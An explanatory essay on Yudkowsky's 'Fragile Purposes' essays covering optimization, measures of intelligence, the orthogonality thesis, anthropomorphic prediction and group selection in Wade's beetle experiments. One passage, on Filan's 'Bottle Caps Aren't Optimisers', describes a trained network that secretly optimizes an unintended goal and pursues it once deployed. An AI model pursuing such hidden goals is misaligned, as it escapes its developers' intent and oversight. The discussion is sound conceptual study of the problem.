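# Yudkowsky's Fragile Purposes essays on optimization, anthropomorphism and intelligence

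## What are these essays, and what does it mean to believe that something is intelligent?

"Fragile Purposes" is a group of ten essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence (AI). Five of them cover what intelligence is in general, how an observer can recognize it, and why people go wrong when they predict a nonhuman mind by imagining themselves in its place. In these five, Yudkowsky treats intelligence as one of a wider class of processes that steer the world toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. Many later arguments about the dangers of advanced AI start from this view.

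In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In 2008 he was posting almost daily on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The five essays first appeared there that year: *Ghosts in the Machine* and *Optimization and the Singularity* in June, *Humans in Funny Suits* in July, *Anthropomorphic Optimism* in August, and *Belief in Intelligence* on October 25.

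The 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* reprints them with five older posts, between a series on evolution and a series on words. The *Rationality Reading Group*, an online group that worked through the book that year, lists the ten as essays 143 to 152. *Fragile Purposes* is not in date order, and the October essay comes first. The book retitles *Optimization and the Singularity* as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Rob Bensinger gives the likely reason in *Minds*, his introduction to this part of the book. Yudkowsky had come to prefer "intelligence explosion" because it set his views apart from other forecasts, such as Ray Kurzweil's of exponential technological progress. The term is I. J. Good's older name for a rapid series of self-improvements by an AI.

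The remaining five essays get less attention here:

- *Artificial Addition* imagines a world as stuck on building calculators as ours was on building AI, where people try everything except working out what addition is.
- *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* separates what someone wants for its own sake from the steps that lead to it.
- *Leaky Generalizations* is about rules that hold for most cases and fail for some, such as "humans have ten fingers".
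- *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* argues that a powerful wish-granter is safe only if it shares everything the wisher cares about.
- *Lost Purposes* describes people who carry on with an activity after the reason for it has gone.

### From humanlike minds to optimization processes

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a post of September 25, 2008, Yudkowsky describes mistakes he made before he thought in these terms. In 2002 he had drafted a long paper on how natural selection produced human intelligence, believing he was writing about AI. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether the AI he had in mind was rather close to the human model. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would be too hard for human engineers to understand as they built it. By 2008 he thought this was a poor excuse. People suppose that a flying machine needs feathers when they do not understand flight, and understanding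 it lets them build the machine in almost any shape.

A science-fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write changed his mind. It involved an imaginary physical effect that works across time and forces a particular outcome. If event C must happen, then so must the earlier event B that leads to it, and so must A, which leads to B. The effect neither thinks nor evolves. Until then he had had two examples, human intelligence and natural selection, and had contrasted the foresight of the first with the blindness of the second. The third example led him to ask what they had in common, and he answered that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

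Yudkowsky thought this better than the usual talk of "achieving goals", which makes people picture someone who wants things. They then wonder whether the machine might see that its goal is foolish or notice that its programmers meant something else, but these questions make no sense for the device in the story. The change also mattered in practice. When Yudkowsky re-examined an AI goal system he had designed in 1997, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, filling the universe with general-purpose tools that nobody would use.

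The vocabulary for these ideas comes from *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008), posted twelve days earlier. Its example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the other ways to arrange those atoms would make a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that do run would suit a driver less well. The possible arrangements form the search space, which is the set of possible outcomes, plans or designs among which a process finds one. The driver's ranking of them from worse to better is a preference ordering. An optimization process is one that reliably produces outcomes ranked high in some such ordering. The Corolla is far from the best possible car, but its designers still had to find a tiny part of the search space to make a car that works. Yudkowsky then measures in bits how small such targets are.

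Nobody has to have the ordering in mind or write it down. For this reason, *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), a later attempt to formalize the idea, drops the word "preference" and refers only to an ordering of states. Yudkowsky does insist that the ordering be consistent. In biology, one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and a population is not optimizing anything as it cycles through them.

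### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

*Belief in Intelligence* opens with the puzzle of what Yudkowsky expects to see when he believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a highly intelligent player. A belief about the world should lead the believer to expect some things and not others, but Yudkowsky plays too weakly to foresee Kasparov's moves. He also imagines Kasparov facing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. Asked for either man's next move, Yudkowsky can only name the move that looks best to him, and in any given position that is the same move for both, so these predictions don't reflect his belief that Kasparov is the better player.

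He expects the game to end in a win for Kasparov, counting resignation as a legal move to a lost position. The greater he thinks Kasparov's advantage is, the more probability he puts on those endings. Suppose one spectator gives Kasparov a 70% chance of winning each game, and another, who thinks the players are equal, gives him 30% and expects many draws. They may agree about the likely next move in every position. But over twenty games, the first expects about fourteen wins for Kasparov and the second about six, so the results will count against at least one of them. The prediction that Kasparov will win fits an enormous number of final positions, but it can still be refuted because it rules out an enormous number of others.

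Yudkowsky also gives an example that does not involve chess. He is visiting an unfamiliar city, and a friend offers to drive him to the airport. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, but he is confident enough of arriving that he gets into the car. If the friend lived on the other side of town, every turn would be different, but Yudkowsky would still predict that they would reach the airport.

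The passenger needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the plane, can plan a drive, and knows the city well enough to carry it out. He can be sure of the last of these without knowing any of the streets himself. He does not need to know the route, or even where the drive begins.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with two ordinary ways of predicting. To forecast the solar system precisely, he writes, we start from the positions of the major bodies and run a model forward step by step. Simpler systems allow a shortcut. If a coin starts as heads and turns over once a minute, we can tell which side will be up after a hundred minutes without working through each turn. The same shortcut also works for minute 37, whereas the passenger can predict where the trip will end but not what happens along the way.

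A commenter named Richard disputed the astronomy, pointing out that astronomers often predict a planet's position from a formula for its orbit around the sun, with corrections for the pull of other planets, and skip the steps in between. He is right, and the example is a bad one. The contrast survives, because the orbital formula, like the rule for the coin, gives every intermediate position as readily as the last. Richard also objected that the passenger's situation is unremarkable. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the device adjusts its actions to produce it. This makes the passenger's situation less mysterious but doesn't damage the argument. Yudkowsky says in the essay that "intelligence"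 is too narrow a word for what he is describing and that "optimization process" is better. But the thermostat example does show that this kind of predictability doesn't prove intelligence.

### Coins and balls

If a thermostat qualifies, perhaps nearly everything does. Tossing a fair coin 10,000 times involves unpredictable steps and a predictable result, but nobody thinks the coin is trying to do anything. No one can predict a single toss, yet the number of heads will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time.

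The prediction about the coin is nearly empty, however, because it covers almost the whole search space. About 95% of all possible sequences of 10,000 tosses have a total in that range. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* made the same point about entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, arguing that to be 99.9999% sure of a class that contains 99.9999% of all states is to know nothing. The coins also don't correct for a disturbance, as a driver does by turning round after a policeman sends him a mile the wrong way. If someone cheats and lays down the first 2,000 coins as heads, the expected total rises to 6,000, because the remaining tosses are no more likely to land tails than before.

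A ball in a bowl is a harder case than the coin. Another commenter used the example of a pinball machine, where the ball's path off the bumpers is beyond calculation but the ball still ends in the hole, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Neither answer to the coin helps here, because the bottom of a bowl is a small target and the ball rolls back to it after a push.

Yudkowsky gives his own answer in *Measuring Optimization Power*, posted two days after *Belief in Intelligence*, where he sets two conditions for describing a system by its goals. First, telling someone what a mind wants and how capable it is must shorten the message they then need to learn what happens next, by more than the length of the description itself. Second, there must be no better description that leaves out goals. A coin that always lands heads fails the second condition, because "it always comes up heads"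 covers everything that "it wants to come up heads" could. The ball in the bowl fails too, because the law of gravity and the shape of the bowl predict its path and speed as well as its resting place. In a 2012 thread, *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target*, a participant applied this argument to water running downhill, saying that gravity is the simpler hypothesis and also accounts for the motions of the planets.

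On this view, an explanation in terms of goals works better than a mechanical account when outside interference makes the steps unpredictable but not the outcome. If a wall is put across the bowl, the ball comes to rest against it, as the mechanical account would predict. Similarly, one commenter noted that gravity does not let water flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. But if the main road is closed, the friend takes a side street. A passenger who had memorized the usual route can no longer predict the turns, while one who knows only that the friend is driving to the airport still expects to get there.

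Another commenter distinguished the pinball from Kasparov in a different way. He argued that the odds of the ball going left or right at each bumper are enough to show that it will reach the bottom, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not show that he wins. That can't be quite right, because anyone who had the odds of every move in every position, for both players, could calculate Kasparov's chance of winning. But nobody has those odds, and nobody could begin to estimate them without assuming that Kasparov is playing to win.

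Hanson objected under *Optimization* that, without some limit on which preferences count, any behavior might be the optimization of some preference, so a clever observer could always invent a goal after the fact. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin tossed 30 times that produces a random-looking string, which someone could explain by saying that a mind wanted exactly that string. He replies that inferring an optimizer's existence, its goal and its ability each uses up some of the evidence, and that the theory is useful only if it then predicts further evidence. "A mind wanted this string" takes as long to state as the string itself and predicts nothing about the next 30 tosses, while "Kasparov wants to win" is short and applies to every game he plays.

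This deals with the ball, but Yudkowsky openly acknowledges that the test depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain mechanically and would not need to refer to human wishes. It could predict Kasparov the way we predict a ball rolling in a bowl, though the calculation would be far more complicated. Philosophers, following Daniel Dennett, call predicting a system from its supposed beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains why this is a weak foundation for worries about AI. People who fear that an AI will act in some new and harmful way outside the laboratory usually say that it will do so because it has the wrong goal. If "has a goal" only means "is predictable by someone who assumes a goal", that explanation is circular and leaves open what makes the system predictable in that way.

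### Looking for the difference in the system

Daniel Filan had a practical reason to want a definition of optimization that does not depend on the observer. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan 2018) describes how a programmer may use one optimization process to find a neural network that earns high reward in training, without realizing that the network itself has begun to optimize for something that has so far coincided with high reward. Once deployed, the network might pursue something nobody wanted. The programmer would like to find this out from the code before running it. But someone who has the code can, in principle, compute the network's behavior mechanically, so a definition that relies on the failure of mechanical prediction does not work here.

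Filan then criticizes a second kind of definition, under which a system optimizes for something if there would be much less of it without the system, or if the system acted randomly. A bottle cap fits this definition because it keeps water in the bottle, yet it is only a rigid object that a designer shaped for the purpose. Filan concedes that Yudkowsky can answer this example by saying that "rigid object of a certain shape" is the simpler description. But Filan is uneasy about this answer, because a system could be easy to predict from its code and still be an optimizer.

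His other example is his own liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. If it failed, he would die and his bank balance would suffer. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. The definition he is criticizing therefore leads to the absurd conclusion that his liver is a superb optimizer of his bank balance. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later added cases of the opposite failure, in which a real optimizer does not pass the test. An example would be a driver with an equally good driver waiting to take over. The car would still reach the airport without the first driver, even though the first driver was steering all along.

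Filan concludes that a definition of optimization should refer to the algorithm inside the system. He recognizes gradient ascent, a standard procedure for finding the highest value of a function, as optimization because he can see that each step improves the result a little. He offers no general definition, and in a later review of his post he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

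*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) also looks for the difference in the system, but in how it responds to disturbance. Flint defines an "optimizing system" as one that moves from any of a wide set of starting states (its basin of attraction) toward a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when someone interferes on the way. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. If someone stops it halfway and replaces the guess with another number, it still arrives at the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result. Builders at work on a house also qualify, because if someone removes a wall at night, they put it back in the morning. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

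The bottle cap is not an optimizing system either. Water inside the bottle stays inside, but a drop placed outside has no tendency to return, so there are at least as many target states as starting states. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimizer. A person who works for money and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

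The ball in the bowl, however, passes, and Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimizing system, though a weak one. A system that also includes a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can cope with far more, including a barrier across the slope, which the robot can lift the ball over. Gravity and a planner therefore differ in degree. Flint also identifies another difference between them, called retargetability. A tiny change to the robot's memory can make it carry the ball to a different spot with the same persistence, whereas no comparably small change to the ball or the valley would do that. Retargetability comes closer than robustness to what people mean when they say that Kasparov has a goal and a ball does not.

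Flint's account better explains what the driver and the thermostat share and the coins lack, and it does not depend on what the observer knows. It is less useful to Filan's programmer, who wanted the answer before running anything. To apply it, someone must either disturb the system and watch what happens, or already understand the code well enough to predict its response.

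## Can intelligence be measured as the power to hit small targets?

A driver who reaches the airport and a champion who wins at chess both bring about something that would be unlikely if nobody were steering. *Measuring Optimization Power* turns that unlikeliness into a number. Take the outcome that a process achieved, count the possible outcomes that rank at least as high in its preference ordering, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The answer is the chance of doing as well by picking at random. These chances are usually tiny, so Yudkowsky takes a logarithm and calls the result optimization power, in bits:

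optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and a process achieves the second best. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the size of the target. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Opening a combination lock with one working code out of 10,000 scores log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

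Scores for unrelated tasks add up, so opening two such locks scores 26.6 bits. One commenter found this odd, because a machine that solves the same puzzle twice doubles its score without being any better at puzzles. The commenter suggested averaging over many attempts to distinguish a system's ability from its performance on one occasion.

A bigger problem is that a thief who deduces the lock's code from the worn keys scores 13.3 bits, and so does a thief who tries all 10,000 codes. Tim Tyler, a commenter on *Optimization*, pointed out that if nobody counts the time or the number of attempts, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Another commenter imagined telling the village idiot the password to a huge abandoned bank account. The idiot could then achieve things that Einstein could not, but nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein. Hanson asked what distinguished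 the measure from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a raw number of bits, and he gave his definition of intelligence the next day.

### Efficiency and breadth

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The word "efficient" keeps the definition from overrating the thief who tries every code, and from ranking natural selection above people. He estimates that evolution has had 3.85 billion years and about 10^44 experiments, and that human engineers given as many of both would make far better products. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

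*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why he rejected some simpler measures. An IQ test compares people with other people, so using one on machines would be like judging the Wright brothers' airplane by a "Fly-Q" based on the average pigeon. A chess rating measures play within the rules, but in real life taking the opponent's queen off the board may be a creative solution. He also considered the average utility a system achieves, where utility is a number for how much the system values an outcome. But utility scales have no fixed zero or unit, so this measure cannot compare two minds that want different things.

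Two AI researchers had reached a similar idea a year earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then make it exact. An agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a numerical reward. Its intelligence is the total reward it can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones:

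Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward there, which is at most 1. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations of what it has seen.

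The sum is less sensitive to luck than Yudkowsky's measure. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Players who say yes get the note, and by the thirteenth any sensible player is saying yes. But players don't know that they will be shot if they say yes to the thirteenth note. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say no and live. A score based on that one outcome favors the dim player, whereas an average over many environments favors the sensible one.

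Legg and Hutter also supply the goal from outside, as a reward, while Yudkowsky wants to infer it from what the system does, so that his measure can cover natural selection. They put no limit on how much computing the agent does, so an agent that examined every possibility before each move would not score lower for it. Yudkowsky meant to give such an agent a lower score.

Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Hanson thought this made little sense. Instead of lumping all resources together, he proposed using a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs and features. One could then ask how much an extra unit of memory or time would improve the result.

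Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources. He also had doubts about the alternative of comparing unlike inputs by their market prices, as economists do. Those prices depend on traders' valuations, which a method for judging a whole mind can't take for granted. It is also hard to measure the "resource" that goes into an essay drawing on a thousand memories, or the "output" that comes out. He thought he might have to settle for ranking minds by what they achieve with equal resources, without putting a number on the difference.

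One of his examples shows how misleading the division can be. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, so their ratios are the same. But hitting a 40-bit target by blind guessing takes about 2^40, or 1.1 trillion, attempts. If each guess takes one operation, the first mind has done no better than chance, while blind guessing at an 80-bit target would take about 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used. The ratio doesn't show this difference because bits are a logarithmic measure and operation counts are not. Comparing each mind with what random guessing could achieve with the same resources would be fairer, and would also separate the two thieves. It would still leave Hanson's problem of how to weigh memory against time.

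### Ten million identical bits

A commenter named Toby raised a different objection, one that better accounting for resources would not answer. He described two tasks in which a program must output ten million bits. In one, neighboring bits must match. In the other, the bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Only two strings pass the first test, all zeros and all ones, so printing either scores 9,999,999 bits. Vastly more strings encode a nice song, so the song scores less. Yet anyone who can program could do the first task in a few lines. Toby later added a version of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. If only two ten-million-bit strings were acceptable answers, solving it would score the same as printing ten million zeros.

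Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems trivial because we see the solution at once and don't notice the work of inventing the program. For someone who guesses at random and is told only "right" or "wrong", the identical bits are the harder target. Toby had in mind how impressive a solution seems to a human, which Yudkowsky thinks is a separate and more complicated notion. It depends on how people simplify a search space and on where they think the work took place. Deep Blue, for example, had to search afresh in every game, even though its programmers had solved their problem once.

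His arithmetic is right, but the reply holds only if the tester doesn't report how close each attempt comes. Another commenter pointed out that with this feedback, the bits are still far easier than the song. A searcher could fix the string one pair of neighbors at a time and finish in about ten million tries. So the difficulty of a search depends on the shape of the space as well as the size of the target.

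The size of the search space can also make the score misleading. A commenter gave the example of compressing the human genome, where it probably makes no difference whether one searches all programs under one gigabyte or all those under ten. But Yudkowsky's formula adds about 72 billion bits to the score for finding the same program in the larger space.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky accepts that some spaces are easier to search than others. He suggests asking how hard it is to find an algorithm that searches the space well. This is close to Legg and Hutter's view that a problem is hard if its simplest good solution is complex. This measure gives the right answer for Toby's first pair, because the instruction to print ten million zeros is short and the instructions for a song are not. It works less well for the traveling salesman problem, because "try every route and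 keep the shortest" is also a short program but would take far too long to run with many cities.

### What would have happened anyway?

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely. When they are not, Yudkowsky uses the probability each outcome would have if no optimizer were at work. The score then measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed there was no optimizer.

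The score can change a great deal with the baseline. Suppose a lock's code is 1234, and one person in ten would type 1234 if asked for any four digits. Opening the lock scores 13.3 bits measured against random keypresses, but only 3.3 measured against what people tend to type. Yudkowsky used a similar point to explain why people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress. They took what is obvious to a human as the baseline, so a machine that could not manage even that seemed to have less than no intelligence.

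The passenger on the way to the airport can't use his own beliefs as the baseline for measuring his friend's skill, because he already believes that his friend will get him there, and so the friend would score almost nothing. To give the friend any credit, he has to imagine the car turning at random, which means removing the driver's skill from his picture of the world while leaving the car and the streets in place. This requires knowing which part of the scene is the driver, and someone looking for a hidden optimizer in a computer program doesn't know which part to remove.

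In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) builds the baseline into the definition as a "default distribution", which is what one expects if the system does not act or takes some default action. One reader objected that the score then depends on what the observer knows, as does Yudkowsky's test for describing a system by its goals. A defender answered that knowing more makes a result less surprising but no less optimized, because the measure always uses the expectations of someone who assumes there is no optimizer. Another reader remarked that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A baseline that reflects this already includes which tasks are hard, which is much of what the measure was supposed to reveal.

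Even with an agreed baseline, a high score is weaker evidence of an optimizer than Yudkowsky suggests. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined knowing in advance that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

The score also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky describes a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly scores one bit, far less than opening the lock. This is harmless if bits measure only rarity, but it causes problems when someone uses them to judge decisions. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by its expected number of bits. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4 to the person choosing. An action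 that guarantees the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. Tossing a coin between the best and the worst scores 0.79 bits on average, even though its average value is 2 and the safe choice is worth 3.

One attempted repair counts the share of expected utility, measured upward from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This fails if someone adds an imaginary catastrophe to the list of outcomes, even one with no chance of happening, because nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding it and the score for anything else falls toward zero. There is little room for a better repair, because a measure that averages over uncertain outcomes and always favors the action with the higher expected utility is just a utility scale with a particular zero and unit.

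A commenter on the post defended the original measure by limiting its scope. Natural selection moves things up an ordering without weighing a 70% chance of one outcome against a 60% chance of another. An agent that must choose between gambles needs to know how much better each outcome is, but a general description of optimization doesn't require this information. This is a reasonable defense of optimization power, but it does less to support the definition of intelligence, since planning under uncertainty is a large part of what people mean by the word.

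### The definition in arguments about AI risk

Nobody can use this definition to calculate that one real mind is twice as intelligent as another, but arguments about AI risk have seldom depended on such calculations. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, adopted it in a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion because it let them avoid human-centered notions of intelligence. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) keeps the division by resources and admits that the result is imprecise. It argues that people worked on self-driving cars for decades without agreeing on what counted as one. However, those engineers could measure accident rates and unassisted miles.

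MIRI values the definition because it concerns performance. Whether an AI can replace human workers, or improve itself without help, does not depend on whether it is conscious. Yudkowsky argues more bluntly in *Optimization* that if a machine wipes out humanity, having called it mechanical and "not really intelligent" will not help the victims.

The definition also makes it easy to state the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The formula takes a preference ordering as an input, and the calculation works the same way whether that ordering puts human flourishing at the top or ranks worlds by their number of paperclips. People who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to see that paperclips are pointless are counting good judgment about goals as part of intelligence, but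 Yudkowsky's definition leaves it out.

Leaving it out does not prove the thesis, because a formula can give a score for every ordering even if no process could score highly on some of them. Yudkowsky describes one such kind of ordering. Bringing order to one part of the world always releases some disorder elsewhere, usually as waste heat. We don't mind, because we don't care where the heat goes. But a mind that cared equally about every detail of the universe, including the heat, could never make things better by its own standards.

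The word "almost" in the thesis allows for such minds. The more serious gap concerns the systems people actually build. Training shapes a system's abilities and goals together, often on the same data, and it might make some combinations common and others very rare. A measure of intelligence can work the same way for any goal, but it doesn't show which goals capable AI systems tend to have. To learn that, one has to study how people train them.

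Some critics complain that the definition assumes the dangerous case. "A powerful optimization process" suggests something that rearranges the world to fit a fixed plan, and few of the things we call intelligent do that. A program that designs airplane wings may test a million shapes in a simulator with no preference about what happens outside it. The measure can also miss intelligence that leaves the world alone. An AI that wanted everything to go on as it would have without the AI would score close to zero however clever it was, because its preferred outcome was already the most likely one.

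This goes too far as an objection to the formula. The formula's outcomes can be wing shapes or chess positions as easily as states of the world, and the wing program scores well on wing shapes without threatening anyone. The objection does apply to arguments that start from a system's great intelligence and conclude that it will steer the world. These arguments switch the outcomes from designs or answers to states of the whole world, so they need separate evidence that the system has preferences about those states.

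MIRI suggests making the definition more precise by averaging a system's performance over a standard set of preferences and environments. The AI that wanted to change nothing would then get a fairer score, since it would also be tested on what it could do in pursuit of other goals. But someone would have to give it those goals without changing its abilities. That would work for Flint's ball-carrying robot, where a small change to the memory sends the ball somewhere else. But if a system's abilities and goals developed together, using the test means assuming that they can be separated, which is what the orthogonality thesis was supposed to establish.

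## Why do people mispredict minds that are not human?

The passenger on the way to the airport uses what his friend wants and can do to predict where the friend will end up. People usually predict each other more directly. When a colleague leaves her laptop on a train, we know roughly how she feels and whom she will call first, because we imagine it happening to us. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky calls this "empathic inference". A human brain is far too complicated for anyone to model cell by cell, but everyone has a brain of nearly the same design. We make our own brain imitate the other person's, including anger we don't feel and beliefs we don't hold, and see what it does.

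This works because people's brains are so alike, which Yudkowsky attributes to sexual reproduction. Each child gets a shuffled half of each parent's genes, so an organ that needs many genes to work together can last only if almost everyone carries those genes. Human minds were also the only ones our ancestors had to understand in detail, since they could catch an animal in a net without working out what it was thinking.

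"Humans in Funny Suits" takes its title from a phrase that science-fiction readers use for unconvincing aliens. A creature made of crystal is still a human in a funny suit if it thinks like a modern English speaker. Yudkowsky found the Americans in the 1960 film *Psycho* stranger than most aliens on television. He argues that knowing a mind is different doesn't solve the problem. We can be told that a creature sees in four spatial dimensions, but we can't make ourselves see that way, and we are no better at feeling an emotion that humans lack. He adds that some processes that build complicated things, such as natural selection, have no emotions at all.

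Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that imitation is the only reason we can understand other people. Philosophers call this view simulation theory, and its rivals hold that we also use general knowledge about how people behave. The passenger does this when he reasons from his friend's goal and ability. Biologists predict natural selection without imitation, by working out which genes would spread. In the 2012 thread *Seq Rerun Humans in Funny Suits*, one commenter on the essay worried that stressing how alien an alien mind must be was creating "another kind of 'woo'".

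### Preferences disguised as predictions

Scientists who know that natural selection has no mind can still make this mistake. Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards and several other biologists believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky uses their error to describe a two-step mistake.

People first go wrong by failing to think of some possibilities. A tribe that expects a food shortage might agree that each couple will have only one child. Nobody would propose that everyone have as many children as possible and then eat each other's. That plan never occurs to people, because a brain that spent time on every terrible idea would be useless. Ignoring such ideas helps people decide what to do, but it hinders them in predicting a process with a different preference ordering, because that process may most prefer an outcome they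 never think of.

In the second step, people defend the prediction. If someone tells them that evolution doesn't work the way they do, they usually look for a reason why evolution, by its own standards, would arrive at the same answer, rather than starting again. Yudkowsky suggests that we inherited this habit from ancestors who were good at persuading a tribe that its interests matched their own. He gives no evidence for that history, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

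The biologists' reason was group selection, the idea that some traits spread because groups that have them do better than other groups. Populations of foxes that bred slowly would be less likely to starve, and their descendants would move into the territories of populations that had died out. As Yudkowsky explains in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, this is possible but difficult, because the rabbits that restrained foxes leave uneaten also feed the cubs of unrestrained ones. A gene for restraint can spread only if

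C/B < F_ST

where C is what restraint costs the fox that practices it, B is the benefit to its neighbors, and F_ST is the average relatedness between neighbors. If restraint costs a fox one unit of reproductive success and gives its neighbors ten, their relatedness must be above 0.1.

Yudkowsky cites a simulation with groups of 25, in which purely altruistic groups did twice as well as purely selfish ones and altruism reduced an individual's reproductive success by only 3%. Altruistic and selfish individuals both survived, but doubling either the group size or the reproductive loss let the selfish ones take over completely.

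### What Wade's beetles did

Yudkowsky's main evidence is an experiment by the biologist Michael J. Wade, who published it in 1976 as *Group Selections Among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium*. Wade started each population with 16 adult flour beetles and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment, he used the populations with the most adults to found the next round of populations, and in another he used those with the fewest. In a control treatment, every population founded one successor regardless of its size, so selection acted only on individuals within populations.

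*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, beetle populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. The control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50.

Yudkowsky writes that selection for small populations did not produce restraint, but that the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". Wade's paper only partly supports this. On average, adults from the small-population treatment ate fewer eggs and larvae than the controls did. When Wade looked at the populations one by one, he found that some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. He concluded that "there are many ways to achieve low population size". Goldsby and colleagues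 also write that cannibalism was higher when small populations were selected, which is true of some of these populations but not of their average.

Wade's selection for small groups produced the ugly solution, cannibalism, but also something like the attractive one, since the beetles laid fewer eggs. That is close to what Yudkowsky says "of course" would not happen. It doesn't vindicate Wynne-Edwards, because Wade picked the small populations himself instead of waiting for famine to do it.

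Nothing in the paper seems to support the claim about female larvae. If some of the small populations had been eating mainly females, the sex ratio should have differed among them, but apparently it did not differ much. Yudkowsky may have confused the sex of the victims with that of the cannibals. *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles* reports that adult females eat eggs at a much higher rate than males do. His version of the experiment is neater and grimmer than the original, and the changes favor his argument.

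He also leaves out the other half of the experiment, in which Wade selected for large populations. In the control populations, selection among individuals was driving numbers down. Wade's selection for large populations overcame that pressure, and those beetles became less cannibalistic. Wade concluded that group selection can be fast and powerful even when individual selection opposes it. Yudkowsky presents the laboratory conditions as too extreme to occur in nature, although he accepts that group selection theory later revived in a mathematically careful form.

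Defenders of group selection have since built on Wade's reading. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, lists twelve laboratory studies that all found a significant response to group selection, larger than the classic models suggested. One reason is that those models mixed individuals from different groups in every generation, while Wade kept each group's descendants together, so differences between groups could build up. Another is that group size depends on how individuals affect each other, which selection on separate individuals can easily miss.

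David Sloan Wilson's favorite example of group selection, in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, is William Muir's experiment with caged hens. When Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, egg production fell, because the best layers were often bullies that kept their neighbors from laying. When he bred from all the hens in the best cages, production rose 160% in six generations. Wilson argues that such groups form much as they might in nature, but that is hard to accept for Muir's cages. A strong response to a breeder's choices also doesn't show how often natural selection acts on groups in this way. Even Goodnight calls using group selection to explain self-regulating populations a "dismal failure".

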